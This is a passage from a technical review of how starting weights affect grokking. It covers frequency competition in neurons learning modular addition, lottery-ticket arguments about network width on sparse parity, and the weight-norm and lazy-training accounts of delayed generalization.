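According to the first two equations, the magnitudes grow when the misalignment is less than a quarter turn and shrink when it is more. The third equation always moves the misalignment toward zero, so the magnitudes of a badly aligned frequency shrink until its misalignment falls below a quarter turn, then grow. Better alignment makes the magnitudes grow faster, and larger magnitudes in turn speed up alignment.

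The equations also explain why one frequency's lead over another widens. Once a frequency is well aligned and has grown a little, $a^2$ is close to $2b^2$, so b′ is about $2pb^2$. Because growth is roughly proportional to $b^2$, the aligned frequency with the larger b grows faster even relative to its size, and the ratio between the two increases. If growth were proportional to b, that ratio would stay constant.

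### A contest between two frequencies

Take two frequencies in the same neuron, both with a = b = κ at the start. Their misalignments are 0.2 and 1.2 radians, or about 11 and 69 degrees. The cosines are 0.98 and 0.36, so the first frequency initially grows 2.7 times as fast. Integrating the equations numerically gives these values, with time in units of 1/(pκ):

| Time | First frequency: b/κ | First frequency: D | Second frequency: b/κ | Second frequency: D | Ratio of the two b values |
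|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.002 | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 20 | under 0.001 | 5.4 | 0.003 | 3.7 |
| 0.62 | 100 | under 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 15 |

The first frequency's magnitude becomes infinite at time 0.625 or so, and the second's at about 0.693. By time 0.4 both are nearly aligned, and the first is only 1.3 times as large. The first gains almost all of its eventual dominance in the last part of the run, while the second follows the same path slightly later.

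No real network reaches infinity. The equations assume that every answer has a probability near 1/p, which stops being true once the scores grow. The gradient then shrinks as the loss falls, and the neurons begin to affect one another. In this example, the first frequency has to grow nearly 70-fold before its lead reaches ten to one.

He and colleagues bound the approximation error only for neurons that start with a single frequency, and only while the weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size. Some of their experiments use 512 neurons and κ = 0.02. At those settings, if each neuron starts with a single frequency, the worst-case bound on the spread of the scores starts at about 0.03 and passes 1 once b has grown about 2.5-fold. The approximation may last longer in practice because different neurons' contributions partly cancel, and smaller starting weights extend it. Still,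 the theory covers the alignment of phases more securely than the later dominance of one frequency.

### What Corollary 6.1 proves

Corollary 6.1, the formal result about the contest, assumes that every frequency in a neuron starts with the same small magnitude κ in both layers and that all the phases are random and independent. It also assumes a squaring activation, the complete addition table, infinitely small training steps and no weight decay.

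Choose a dominance level ε between 0 and 1, and let $t_\varepsilon$ be the first time at which every other frequency's output magnitude is at most ε times the winner's. With probability at least $1-\widetilde\Theta(p^{-c})$, the winner is the frequency with the smallest starting misalignment, and

$$t_\varepsilon \lesssim \frac{\pi^2 p^{-(2c+3)}}{\kappa} + \frac{(c+1)\log p+\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}{p\kappa\{1-2c^2\pi^2(\log p/p)^2\}}$$

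Here c is a constant between 0 and 1, the tilde hides logarithmic factors, and ≲ means "at most a constant times". The time is therefore at most of order log p/(pκ). This bound is loose, because the equations imply that a well-aligned frequency diverges after about 0.62/(pκ) for any p.

The proof first shows that if two frequencies start at the same size, the better-aligned one never becomes the smaller of the two. With high probability, the two best-aligned frequencies also differ enough in initial alignment for a measurable gap in size to open, after which the ratio of their sizes grows faster than exponentially. The proof leaves out the equations' error terms, so it applies to an idealized model that a real network follows only approximately and only at first.

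The appendix proof of this result uses the smaller of D and 2π − D as the misalignment, which is the distance from zero the short way around the circle. The main text instead defines it as the larger of the two, which cannot be right. A frequency with D = 0.2 would then have a misalignment of 6.08, while the worst possible frequency, with D = π, would have the smallest misalignment and win.

For ordinary networks, the most important assumption is that all frequencies start with equal magnitudes. With ordinary random weights, the magnitudes vary across frequencies with a standard deviation of about half their mean. A fairly small difference in magnitude can outweigh a large misalignment, because doubling a frequency's starting magnitudes in both layers halves the time it takes to diverge. In the example above, the second frequency would dominate if its starting magnitudes were 12% larger.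 Even a frequency that starts a quarter turn out of alignment diverges at a time of about 0.75, compared with 0.62 for perfect alignment, so starting magnitudes about 21% larger make up for it.

He and colleagues state informally that the winning frequency has large starting magnitudes and a small misalignment. When one frequency has larger magnitudes and another is better aligned, the corollary does not determine which wins, but one could integrate the three equations separately for each frequency and see which grows fastest.

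### From one neuron to the whole network

A neuron with a single frequency and aligned phases cannot solve the task alone. Its contribution to the score of answer j is proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\big(w(x-y)/2\big)\,\big\{\cos(w(x+y-j)) + 2\cos(wj+2\phi) + \cos(w(x+y+j)+4\phi)\big\}$$

The first term in the braces is largest at the right answer. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase φ. If many neurons share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle, these errors cancel while the useful terms add up. He and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely many neurons, phases that start evenly spread stay that way under idealized training.

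The factor in front of the braces also depends on x and y, which leaves some error even when every frequency is present. The total score has its highest peak at x + y and two false peaks, half as high, at 2x and 2y. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer is 8 and the false peaks are at 6 and 10. The network still gives the right answer, and assigns it high probability once its weights are large enough.

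*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar result for ReLU neurons with separate weights for the two inputs. The input phases are random, and the output phase is their sum, as in Gromov's hand-written solution. When both inputs share the same weights, this sum is 2φ. As the number of neurons grows, the probability that the network answers correctly tends to 1. Aligned phases are therefore useful with ReLU too, but the weights are set by hand, so the result does not show that training aligns the phases.

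If a separate lottery decides each neuron's frequency, every frequency has the same chance of winning in each neuron. A network with 512 neurons and 11 frequencies would have about 47 neurons per frequency, and a wide network would use every frequency because each added neuron gives each frequency another chance to win. The five transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained kept only a few of their 56 frequencies. The lottery can therefore explain why a neuron specializes, but something else must remove whole frequencies from such a network. Which frequencies the network keeps is a separate question from which one wins in a given neuron.

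Frequency selection can also happen across the whole network. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) studies a related model with a squared-error loss, in which each hidden unit multiplies three sets of weights. As the random starting weights approach zero, training selects frequencies greedily, and each learned frequency lowers the loss by 1/p of the initial loss. These results also assume training on the complete addition table and do not address grokking.

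### What experiments with ReLU show

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23. They trained on all 529 pairs with the AdamW optimizer, starting from ordinary random weights that they normalized for stability. By the end of training, every neuron had one dominant frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase. All 11 frequencies appeared, the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly, and the neurons had similar magnitudes.

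This final pattern matches the theory, but it does not show that the predicted frequency won in each neuron. To show how the frequencies compete, He and colleagues switched to the squaring activation and small starting weights, and followed every frequency in one neuron. The eventual winner began with a fairly large magnitude and a small misalignment. They found the same trend when they varied these two starting values and compared magnitudes after 10,000 steps. The growth rates in the equations also do not carry over directly to the ReLU experiments, because AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size.

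One test supports using squaring as a stand-in for ReLU. After training a ReLU network, He and colleagues replaced the activation function without changing any weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, $x^2$, $x^4$, $x^8$ and the exponential function, but fell to about 4%, chance level, with $x$ and $x^3$. The finished network depends on the even part of the activation, the part that treats $x$ and $-x$ alike, and ReLU and squaring both have one. However, the test covers only the finished solution, and two activations that work equally well at the end of training can still produce different contests between frequencies during training.

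A ReLU neuron that starts with a single frequency picks up small amounts of others during training. In one neuron that started at frequency 1, the input weights had picked up a little of frequencies 3 and 5 after 30,000 steps, and the output weights a little of 2 and 3. He and colleagues prove that, for large p, the gradient at r times the original frequency is smaller by a factor of about $r^2$, so a frequency that already dominates a neuron stays dominant. They do not prove that one frequency comes to dominate a ReLU neuron that starts with a mix of eleven.

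Training with squaring is also often unstable because, under the same growth equations, neurons that happen to start well aligned outgrow the rest and dominate the network's output. Keeping the size of the gradient fixed at each step reduces the problem. ReLU networks reliably learn the expected pattern, but the proof of the contest applies to squaring, which is less reliable.

### The contest during grokking

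Training on the complete table leaves no test set, so it cannot produce grokking. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained on a random 75% of the pairs and used a weight decay of 2.0. They tracked the phase misalignment, the total weight norm and how strongly each neuron concentrated on one frequency. For the last measure they used the inverse participation ratio,

$$\text{IPR}(v) = \frac{\sum_i v_i^4}{\left(\sum_i v_i^2\right)^2}$$

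where v lists the neuron's frequency components. The ratio is 1 if a single component is nonzero and 1/n if n components are equal.

They divide the run into three stages.

1. **Memorization.** The loss gradient dominates and the weights grow quickly. Every frequency in a neuron grows, at different speeds, and by about step 2,200 one of them has begun to stand out. The others remain as noise, and the network fits the training pairs with this mixture.
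2. **Fast generalization.** The weight norm keeps rising while the training loss falls further. The leading frequency continues to grow, but weight decay removes the weaker ones. Test loss falls steeply until about step 10,000.
3. **Slow cleanup.** The training loss is now so small that weight decay is the main force. The weight norm falls and test accuracy creeps up to 100%. The contest is already over, and only leftover noise is disappearing.

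Test accuracy reaches about 70% during memorization because this network, like Minegishi and colleagues', ignores the order of its inputs, so it also gets the reverse of each memorized pair right. With 75% of the table used for training, about 95 of the 132 test pairs should be such reversed pairs. The network got all of the remaining 37 or so wrong at the end of memorization, so the 70% accuracy is not a sign of early generalization.

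Symmetry also affects which training pairs the network memorizes first. By about step 1,000 the network had learned the pairs that appear in both orders, but its accuracy on pairs that appear in only one order had dropped to zero. It learned those later. A pair that appears in both orders counts twice in the loss, so fitting it first lowers the loss more.

On this account, the starting weights mainly affect which frequency a neuron uses, and weight decay strongly affects when the network generalizes. The link between the contest and grokking is less certain than the contest itself. The equations leave out weight decay and assume the complete table, whereas in this run a quarter of the pairs are missing and frequencies within a neuron can interact. The three stages are an interpretation of measurements from a training run, and the corollary does not predict how long any of them lasts.

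### A single neuron that does not pick a frequency

Memana (2026) proves in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that training does not always drive a ReLU neuron toward one frequency. The paper answers an open problem that the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote under the direction of the mathematician Lionel Levine.

The setting is a network with one ReLU neuron, trained on all $p^2$ pairs for a prime p of at least 5. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for choosing among answers) by gradient flow, with no weight decay. The neuron has separate weights u and v for the two inputs and output weights w, so the score of answer c is

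$$\max(0,\,u(x)+v(y))\,w(c)$$

One neuron cannot learn the whole table. The problem was only whether its weights, ignoring their overall size, must settle on a single frequency. The proposed answer was that they do, with probability 1, if the neuron starts active, meaning that at least one pair gives it a positive input.

Memana starts with weights for which only the pair (0, 0) activates the neuron. The right answer is 0, but the neuron's output weight for 0 is lower than its weights for all other answers, so any activation favours the wrong answers. Training reduces the activation to zero in a finite time. No pair then activates the neuron, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change again.

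In the frozen weights, each of the three lists has one value at position 0 and another everywhere else. Once the constant part is removed, every frequency has an equal share of the total squared weight, 2/(p − 1), which is one half when p = 5 and about 1.8% when p = 113. Starting weights close enough to this example lead to the same kind of failure. These weights fill a small region, so random Gaussian weights land there with a probability above zero.

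The claim also fails for some neurons that never die. An appendix that GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana edited describes another region of starting weights, where a neuron stays active forever but responds only to (0, 0). The neuron memorizes that one entry, its weights grow without limit, and every frequency again has a share of 2/(p − 1). The appendix also shows neurons dying under ordinary gradient descent with fixed steps, and under smooth versions of ReLU that are exactly zero for negative inputs.

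The competition equations help explain what goes wrong. In the example where the neuron dies, all frequencies start with the same magnitude and a misalignment of π. In a simple version of the memorizing example, they are also tied, but with a misalignment of 0. In a squaring neuron trained on the complete table, the slightest disturbance would break such a tie, because each frequency grows separately. But a ReLU neuron that responds to only one pair receives a gradient close to a spike, so all the frequencies keep changing together.

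The counterexample shows that Corollary 6.1 cannot be extended to every active ReLU neuron. It does not contradict the corollary itself, which concerns small starting weights and a squaring activation that has no dead region. Memana does not estimate how often the failure occurs, but starts like these must be extremely rare when p is large. A neuron with random Gaussian weights is active on about half of all pairs on average, while the example with p = 113 requires it to be inactive on all but one of the 12,769 pairs.

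The result also does not cover activations that are positive everywhere, such as softplus (a smoothed ReLU), or training that uses momentum, small batches or Adam. The 512-neuron experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the counterexample does not show whether a neuron in those networks could end up without a dominant frequency.

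## The view that wider networks hold more lucky neurons

In modular addition, a neuron can be useful at any frequency. Other tasks have only one right combination of inputs, and most neurons start with weights that do little to help them learn it. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* that width (the number of neurons in a hidden layer) helps on such tasks because a larger set of random neurons is more likely to include a few "lottery tickets", or neurons with good starting weights.

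### Sparse parity

Their task is sparse parity, which Merrill and colleagues also used in their work on sparse subnetworks. Picture n switches, of which only k control a light bulb. Flipping any one of those k switches changes the bulb's state. The learner sees random settings of all n switches, together with the state of the bulb, and must work out which k matter. If each input $x_i$ is +1 or −1 and S is the set of relevant inputs, the label is their product:

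$$\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

Knowing only four of the five relevant inputs doesn't help predict the label, because their product agrees with it just half the time. With 50 inputs, there are 2,118,760 possible sets of five. A few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the right set, and solving a system of linear equations finds it quickly if every label is correct. Computer scientists believe that methods able to tolerate wrong labels need far more computation, nearly as much as trying every set. Gradient training faces a similar obstacle.

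### What makes a neuron lucky

Gradient training can still succeed because the relevant inputs leave a faint trace in a neuron's gradient. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, described this trace with a quantity called the Fourier gap. Let f(x) be 1 when a ReLU neuron is active and 0 when it is not. For a simple loss, the strength of the gradient's push on input weight i is

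$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\chi_S(x)\,x_i\big]\,\right|$$

If input i is relevant, multiplying by $x_i$ cancels its factor in the label and leaves a product of k − 1 inputs. If it is irrelevant, the product has k + 1 inputs. The average of f times such a product is a Fourier coefficient of f, written $\hat f$. (These coefficients describe products of inputs, not waves around a circle.) The neuron has a Fourier gap of γ if

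$$|\hat f(S^-)| \ge |\hat f(S^+)|+\gamma$$

for every set $S^-$ that leaves out one relevant input and every set $S^+$ that adds one irrelevant input. With a positive gap, every relevant weight gets a stronger push than every irrelevant one.

A neuron with a smaller gap needs more data, because measuring an average to within γ takes roughly 1/γ² examples. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of examples needed.

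In one example, four of 51 inputs are relevant. A neuron whose input weights all equal 1 is active when most inputs are +1. The exact formula for this majority function gives a push of 0.00115 on each relevant weight and 0.00007 on each irrelevant one. The gap is about 0.0011, so the neuron needs something like 870,000 examples.

A neuron could instead start with a weight of 1 on only 11 inputs and zero on the rest. If those 11 include all four relevant inputs, the gap is 0.0078 and about 16,000 examples are enough. But only one in 757 random choices of 11 inputs includes all four. Sparse starting weights therefore make lucky neurons rare, but those neurons learn from much less data.

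### Trading data, width, time and luck

Edelman and colleagues use a lower bound to show that a learner has to pay for sparse parity somehow. Suppose a model has r parameters and trains for T steps, with gradients accurate to within τ. If

$$\frac{rT}{\tau^2\delta}\le\frac12\binom{n}{k}$$

then for at least one parity, the first T steps are independent of the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights. Accuracy τ takes about 1/τ² examples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of parameters times the number of steps times the number of examples must therefore exceed half of $\delta\binom{n}{k}$ for the model to succeed with probability δ. A learner with little data can use a larger model or train for longer. It can also accept a small chance of success, which is the part of the trade that Edelman and colleagues call luck.

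The proof relies on a single gradient having almost no correlation with most possible parities. For some target, a little noise can therefore hide the signal at every step.

The bound describes how the required resources grow with n and k, but it is very loose for small problems. With 50 inputs, five of them relevant, and an even chance of success, the product of the three resources must exceed about 530,000. A network with 100 hidden neurons has about 5,200 parameters and, with batches of 32 examples, would pass that threshold in four steps.

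The upper bounds show that wider neural networks can learn from less data. Each neuron starts with s nonzero input weights. The requirements below leave out constant factors.

| Starting weights | Width | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| s well above k | $(n/s)^k$ | $n^2(s/k)^{k-1}$ |
| s below k | $(n/k)^s$ | $(n/k)^{k-s-1}$ |

When s is well above k, a lucky neuron connects to all the relevant inputs and some others, like the 11-input neuron above. Reducing s requires more neurons but fewer examples. When s is below k, a lucky neuron connects only to relevant inputs, and training has to add the remaining k − s. In the example with 51 inputs, if a neuron starts connected to two of the four relevant inputs, with tiny weights on the rest, training pushes its weights on the two missing inputs about 47 times as strongly as those on the irrelevant ones.

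For s above k, the guarantee is that a full training run ends with a low loss. For s below k, Edelman and colleagues analyse just one gradient step. They prove that after this step the network contains a subnetwork that approximates the parity, but not that further training would make the whole network use it.

### The odds at different widths

A simple calculation shows how width can replace luck. Suppose there are 50 inputs, five of them relevant, and each neuron starts with two nonzero weights in random positions. Call a neuron lucky if both weights fall on relevant inputs. The chance of that is

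$$q=\frac{\binom{5}{2}}{\binom{50}{2}}=\frac{10}{1225}\approx0.8\%$$

and the chance that at least one of r neurons is lucky is $1-(1-q)^r$.

| Width | Average number of lucky neurons | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 56% | 0.02% |
| 500 | 4.1 | 98% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | over 99.9% | 82% |

This is an illustration rather than a theorem, because one lucky neuron cannot compute the parity alone. The proof for s below k assumes an even k and uses about k + 1 lucky neurons with suitable biases (constants added to their inputs). Needing six lucky neurons instead of one raises the required width considerably, but rare starting weights still become almost certain to appear once the network is wide enough.

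### Tests on sparse parity

Edelman and colleagues tested the trade-off in about 200,000 training runs. They trained networks with one hidden layer on parities of three or four inputs out of 50 to 300. Width ranged from 10 to 100,000 neurons, and the training set ranged from 100 to a million examples. They ran 50 trials for each combination and counted a trial as successful if test error fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps.

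Wider networks succeeded with smaller training sets. At some dataset sizes, increasing width alone raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Extra width never clearly lowered the success rate, and the few declines, such as from 98% to 96%, were within the expected random variation. Extra data helped less reliably, since some networks succeeded at one dataset size, failed at a larger one and succeeded again at a still larger one. Networks grokked near the smallest workable dataset size, taking many more steps to generalize.

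The pattern held both for ordinary dense starting weights and for sparse ones, where each neuron starts with two nonzero weights, although the sparse start worked better. The proofs cover only sparse starts, so the evidence for dense starts is experimental.

In a separate experiment, Edelman and colleagues tested whether particular starting weights were responsible. They trained a network of 100 neurons on a parity of five inputs out of 50, starting each neuron with two nonzero weights. After training, they kept the five neurons with the largest weights, reset those neurons' weights to their starting values and retrained them alone on new random batches. The five neurons performed poorly at first but improved quickly. When they drew new starting weights for five-neuron networks, the large majority of runs did not improve in this way.

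The rewound and redrawn networks were the same size, and the rewound one learned even with new batches, so the difference must come from the starting weights. The selection kept or removed whole neurons, whereas the masks of Minegishi and colleagues chose connections within them. The selection still used hindsight, because the same five neurons would probably not be lucky for a different parity.

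At least one of the five successful neurons in this experiment almost certainly started with a weight on an irrelevant input, because a network of 100 neurons has only about a 0.1% chance of containing five whose two weights both fall on relevant inputs. About 18 neurons in 100 start with exactly one weight on a relevant input, and some of these starts may have been lucky enough.

The networks in this experiment saw new examples at every step, so they had no fixed training set to memorize and could not grok. The result is about whether a small network learns and gives no direct evidence about how long a network stays on the plateau after memorizing.

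### Extra neurons as extra draws

If width only gave training more independent chances, we might expect the luckiest of many neurons to finish far ahead of a typical one. Barak and colleagues found little sign of this when they trained on a constant supply of new examples. In a million runs, none finished much faster than usual, though some took far longer. Running many copies would therefore help avoid a very slow run but hardly shorten a typical one. On a parity of three inputs out of 40, training time also stopped falling at large widths.

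Barak and colleagues' results still suggest that initialization is important. Runs with the same starting weights took similar times to learn even with different random batches, while runs with different starting weights varied widely. But they explain learning as a process that steadily amplifies the Fourier gap, which takes time even in a neuron that starts well. The idea of width as parallel search fits success rates on small datasets better than training speed.

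The draws may also not be independent. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?* (2024) compares one wide network with several narrow ones joined together. The gradient can strengthen each neuron's response to a useful signal, but weight decay counteracts this. In the joined narrow networks, some neurons lost signals they had begun to learn, while the wide network kept them all.

In *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which the data form four clusters, with opposite clusters in the same class. The best solution needs at least one neuron aligned with each cluster, so four neurons are enough in principle. But if each neuron is equally likely to start closest to any cluster, four neurons cover all four clusters only 9% of the time, while ten do so 78% of the time. In the version without noise, a network that doesn't cover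 all four clusters at the start never does.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that, with moderate noise, showing easier examples first helped many poorly initialized networks succeed, so a bad initialization does not always determine the outcome. This order helped less as the network became wider, which suggests that extra neurons and a helpful data order solve the same problem.

Adding neurons cannot make up for every initialization. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) examines parities that involve all or nearly all of the inputs. For the full parity, training works when every starting weight is +1 or −1, even with a tiny amount of random noise added, but fails with a large enough constant amount of noise. Success in this case depends on the distribution from which all the weights are drawn, not on whether one neuron gets a lucky draw.

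Other work finds that wider networks have better odds, but doesn't trace this to individual neurons. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar et al., 2026) proves that once a network is wide enough, the probability of starting close to a perfect solution grows with width. Part of the reason is that a wider network can represent the same function in more ways, for example by splitting one neuron into two copies that share its output. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026), the accuracy of tickets (the subnetworks left after pruning) rose with width and came close to its maximum at 128 to 256 neurons. At those widths, the rule for choosing the ticket made little difference, as one would expect if wide networks contain many adequate subnetworks.

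### Width and grokking on modular arithmetic

The argument should matter less for modular addition, where, according to He and colleagues, almost every neuron can end up with a usable frequency. Extra neurons may still help spread out the phases and frequencies, but the network does not depend on a one-in-a-hundred neuron.

In Kataria (2026), *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, width does have a small effect on timing. The study covers 384 combinations of settings for networks with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Among the 297 runs that grokked, generalization time T was approximately

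$$T\approx\frac{C}{D^{2.04}\,\lambda^{0.64}\,\eta^{0.5}\,H^{0.27}}$$

where D is the share of pairs used for training, λ the weight decay, η the learning rate, H the width and C a constant. Doubling the width made generalization about 1.2 times faster, compared with about four times faster for doubling the training data.

The width estimate is uncertain. It comes from only three widths (128, 256 and 512), and two standard errors either way allow a speed-up of 1.05 to 1.4 times per doubling. H also set the embedding size, so the wider networks had larger embeddings as well as more hidden neurons. Kataria ran most combinations with a single seed, so the fit cannot show how often a network of a given width would fail. Weight decay had a much clearer effect on whether runs grokked. Nearly all did at a weight decay of 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1.

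Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, found a trade-off between width and data similar to the one in sparse parity. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with 11 seeds per setting. Networks with a hidden size of 64 reached nearly perfect test accuracy with about 3,000 training pairs, while those with a hidden size of 32 needed about 4,000. Networks with a hidden size of 8 could not memorize 3,000 pairs, and whether and how quickly they began to generalize varied between seeds.

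Huang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits, and their experiments do not test for lucky neurons. Their accuracies are also averages over seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) shows that on some synthetic tasks, models of the same size split into successes and failures, so the average can rise because more runs succeed. The lottery argument predicts that kind of change, but an average cannot distinguish it from every run improving a little.

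A wider network can be more likely to generalize without being more likely to do so late, so whether width makes grokking more reliable also depends on what "reliable" means. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers on modular division, with embedding widths from 10 to 1,000 and ten seeds for each setting. They measured how long the networks took to generalize on the division task and how long they took to memorize an equal amount of data with random labels.

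Generalization time fell roughly as $P^{-1.11}$, where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the width of a large transformer roughly quadruples P, which would make generalization about 4.7 times faster. This effect is much stronger than in Kataria's networks, so the benefit of width seems to depend heavily on the type of network and how the experimenter enlarges it.

Memorization sped up even more sharply over much of the range. Small transformers that could learn the task generalized without a delay, because they learned the rule faster than they memorized the answers. Above a certain size, memorization was faster, and all ten seeds showed a delay. That size correlated closely with the size at which the two measured times were equal, but was typically about a third smaller. For the primes 197 and 199, no size that Song and Ye tried produced a delay in every seed. Extra width can therefore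 create a grokking delay even though it makes generalization happen sooner.

### Random transformers

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested how much a network can do with its random starting weights. They froze the middle layers of a two-layer transformer at initialization and trained only the embeddings and the output layer on addition modulo 199, using 95% of the pairs for training.

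| Width | Middle layers frozen | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

The figures are median test accuracies over ten random starts. At width 1,024, the frozen layers contained about 25 million random weights, and training adjusted only about 200,000 other weights. The trained network arranged the numbers in circles, as ordinarily trained networks do, and passed them through the random layers in a way that produced the right answers.

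The random layers apparently failed at width 16 because they did not contain a suitable calculation. They had enough space, since Zhong and Andreas describe a solution that needs a width of only six, and the fully trained network of width 16 nearly solved the task. At width 1,024, random layers contained a suitable calculation so reliably that the particular random draw hardly mattered.

In the first layer of the wide random network, though, training had found a useful low-dimensional space spread across the whole layer rather than a small group of lucky neurons. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3.3% of the variation in the layer's activity, while ten well-chosen directions, each a weighted combination of all the neurons, accounted for 63.6%. Keeping a few neurons and removing the rest would therefore not isolate the space. The experiment supports the idea that wide random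 networks already contain useful calculations, but in a different form from the five-neuron parity ticket. It does not explain the grokking delay, because Zhong and Andreas measured accuracy after a fixed amount of training.

Their embeddings were free to change, which was essential. When they trained only the output layer, the network fitted 47.9% of the training pairs but got 0.4% of the test pairs right. A very wide network can have a similar problem even when every weight is trained, because under some settings each weight moves so little that the hidden features stay almost as they were at initialization (the kernel regime). On sparse parity, a network with fixed features needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as $n^k$, however many neurons it has. Lucky neurons reduce the need for data only if training can strengthen their connections to the relevant inputs and weaken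 the others. In the experiments of Edelman and colleagues, success rates did not fall even at 100,000 neurons, so the neurons seem to have been free enough to change under their settings.

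## The view that weight size and circuit competition set the timing

Multiplying every starting weight by the same number leaves their relative sizes unchanged, so any promising subnetwork is still there and the strongest frequency in each neuron is still the strongest. Yet this change can create or remove a grokking delay, which is the best reason to think that timing depends on overall properties of the starting weights rather than on a particular subnetwork or neuron.

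### Weight norm and two loss curves

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) studied how training and test loss depend on w, the L2 norm of the weights. They held the norm at a fixed value, trained the network to find the best weights with that norm, and recorded both losses.

Training loss plotted against the weight norm is shaped like an L. It is high when the weights are very small, then falls to nearly zero and stays there as the norm grows. Test loss is shaped like a U, with its lowest point near an intermediate norm $w_c$. Above $w_c$, many sets of weights fit the training data, but most generalize badly.

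A network that starts well above $w_c$ soon reaches one of these bad solutions. Its training loss is then almost zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes and weight decay is the main thing still moving the weights. If weight decay of strength γ shrinks the norm exponentially from its starting value $w_0$, the network reaches $w_c$ after a time

$$t\approx\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

A network that starts at or below $w_c$ has no such journey to make and should generalize without a delay.

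Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to imitate another. When its starting weights were half the standard size, it generalized quickly whatever the weight decay. At twice the standard size, it failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized late with a little, and sooner with more. They also produced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights and cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000.

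Networks grok modular addition with standard starting weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's representation of the numbers, which is random at first. Fitting the training pairs takes larger weights with a bad representation than with a good one. In their transformer, the weight norm rose during memorization and then fell below its starting value as the network generalized. When they started the weights at 80% of the standard size and held the norm there, the delay in generalization almost disappeared.

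The formula underestimates real delays. Kataria found that the weight norm at the start of generalization was typically 0.42 times its value at memorization. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, weights shrink by 0.1% per step if no gradient opposes the change, so they would reach that fraction in about 870 steps. Nanda and colleagues' transformer, trained with those settings, took about ten times as long to get from memorization to generalization. The fuller analysis in *Omnigrok* allows for a longer delay, because the gradient opposes further shrinkage once the weights are small enough for training loss to start rising. The network then moves slowly along that boundary while its representation improves.

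The weight norm also doesn't capture the effect of the data. *Deep Grokking* (2024) compared two networks of the same depth trained on different amounts of data. The networks generalized differently even though their norms changed in nearly the same way during training.

### Lazy training

Large starting weights have a second effect. A small relative change in them is enough to alter the output, so a network can fit its training data in the kernel regime, with its hidden features almost unchanged. This is also called lazy training, and a linear approximation describes it well:

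$$f(\theta,x)\approx f(\theta_0,x)+\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient of the network's output at the starting weights $\theta_0$ gives a fixed list of features of the input x, and training only changes how much each one contributes. The kernel is the dot product of these gradients for two inputs, and it measures how similar the inputs' features are in the untrained network.

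Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a grokking network first fits its data without learning new features (lazy training) and learns them only later (rich training). On this account, weight size matters because large weights make training lazy, and anything else that makes training lazy should have the same effect.

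Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a number α without changing the starting weights. A larger α makes training lazier. In a two-layer network, the outcome depended on $\sigma^2\alpha$, where σ is the scale of the starting weights, so doubling the weights had the same effect as quadrupling α. Lowering α removed the delay on handwritten digits and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* warns that the learning rate can confound such comparisons. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the learning rate in their main experiments to keep early training comparable.

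They also found a case of grokking that a shrinking weight norm cannot explain. A network with 100 hidden neurons grokked addition modulo 23 under plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and its weight norm rose during training.

Lazy training delays generalization only if the initial features suit the task badly. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues created labels to match particular patterns in the initial kernel. The network generalized at once when the labels matched the strongest pattern, grokked when they matched the 70th strongest, and never generalized when they matched the 100th. Starting weights can therefore affect timing through the whole set of features they create, even if no single subnetwork is special.

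### Why fixed features fail at modular addition

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) used a symmetry argument in *Why Do You Grok?* to prove that the initial features of a wide range of networks are poorly suited to modular addition.

1. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and its starting weights are independent random draws. If someone renamed the inputs and the answers, it would learn equally well on average.
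2. Learning the addition table is therefore as hard as learning a table in which someone has shuffled those names at random.
3. In the kernel regime, the features are fixed before training. With n training pairs, the network can only combine about np fixed functions, and these cannot come close to most of the shuffled tables unless n is comparable to $p^2$, the size of the whole table.

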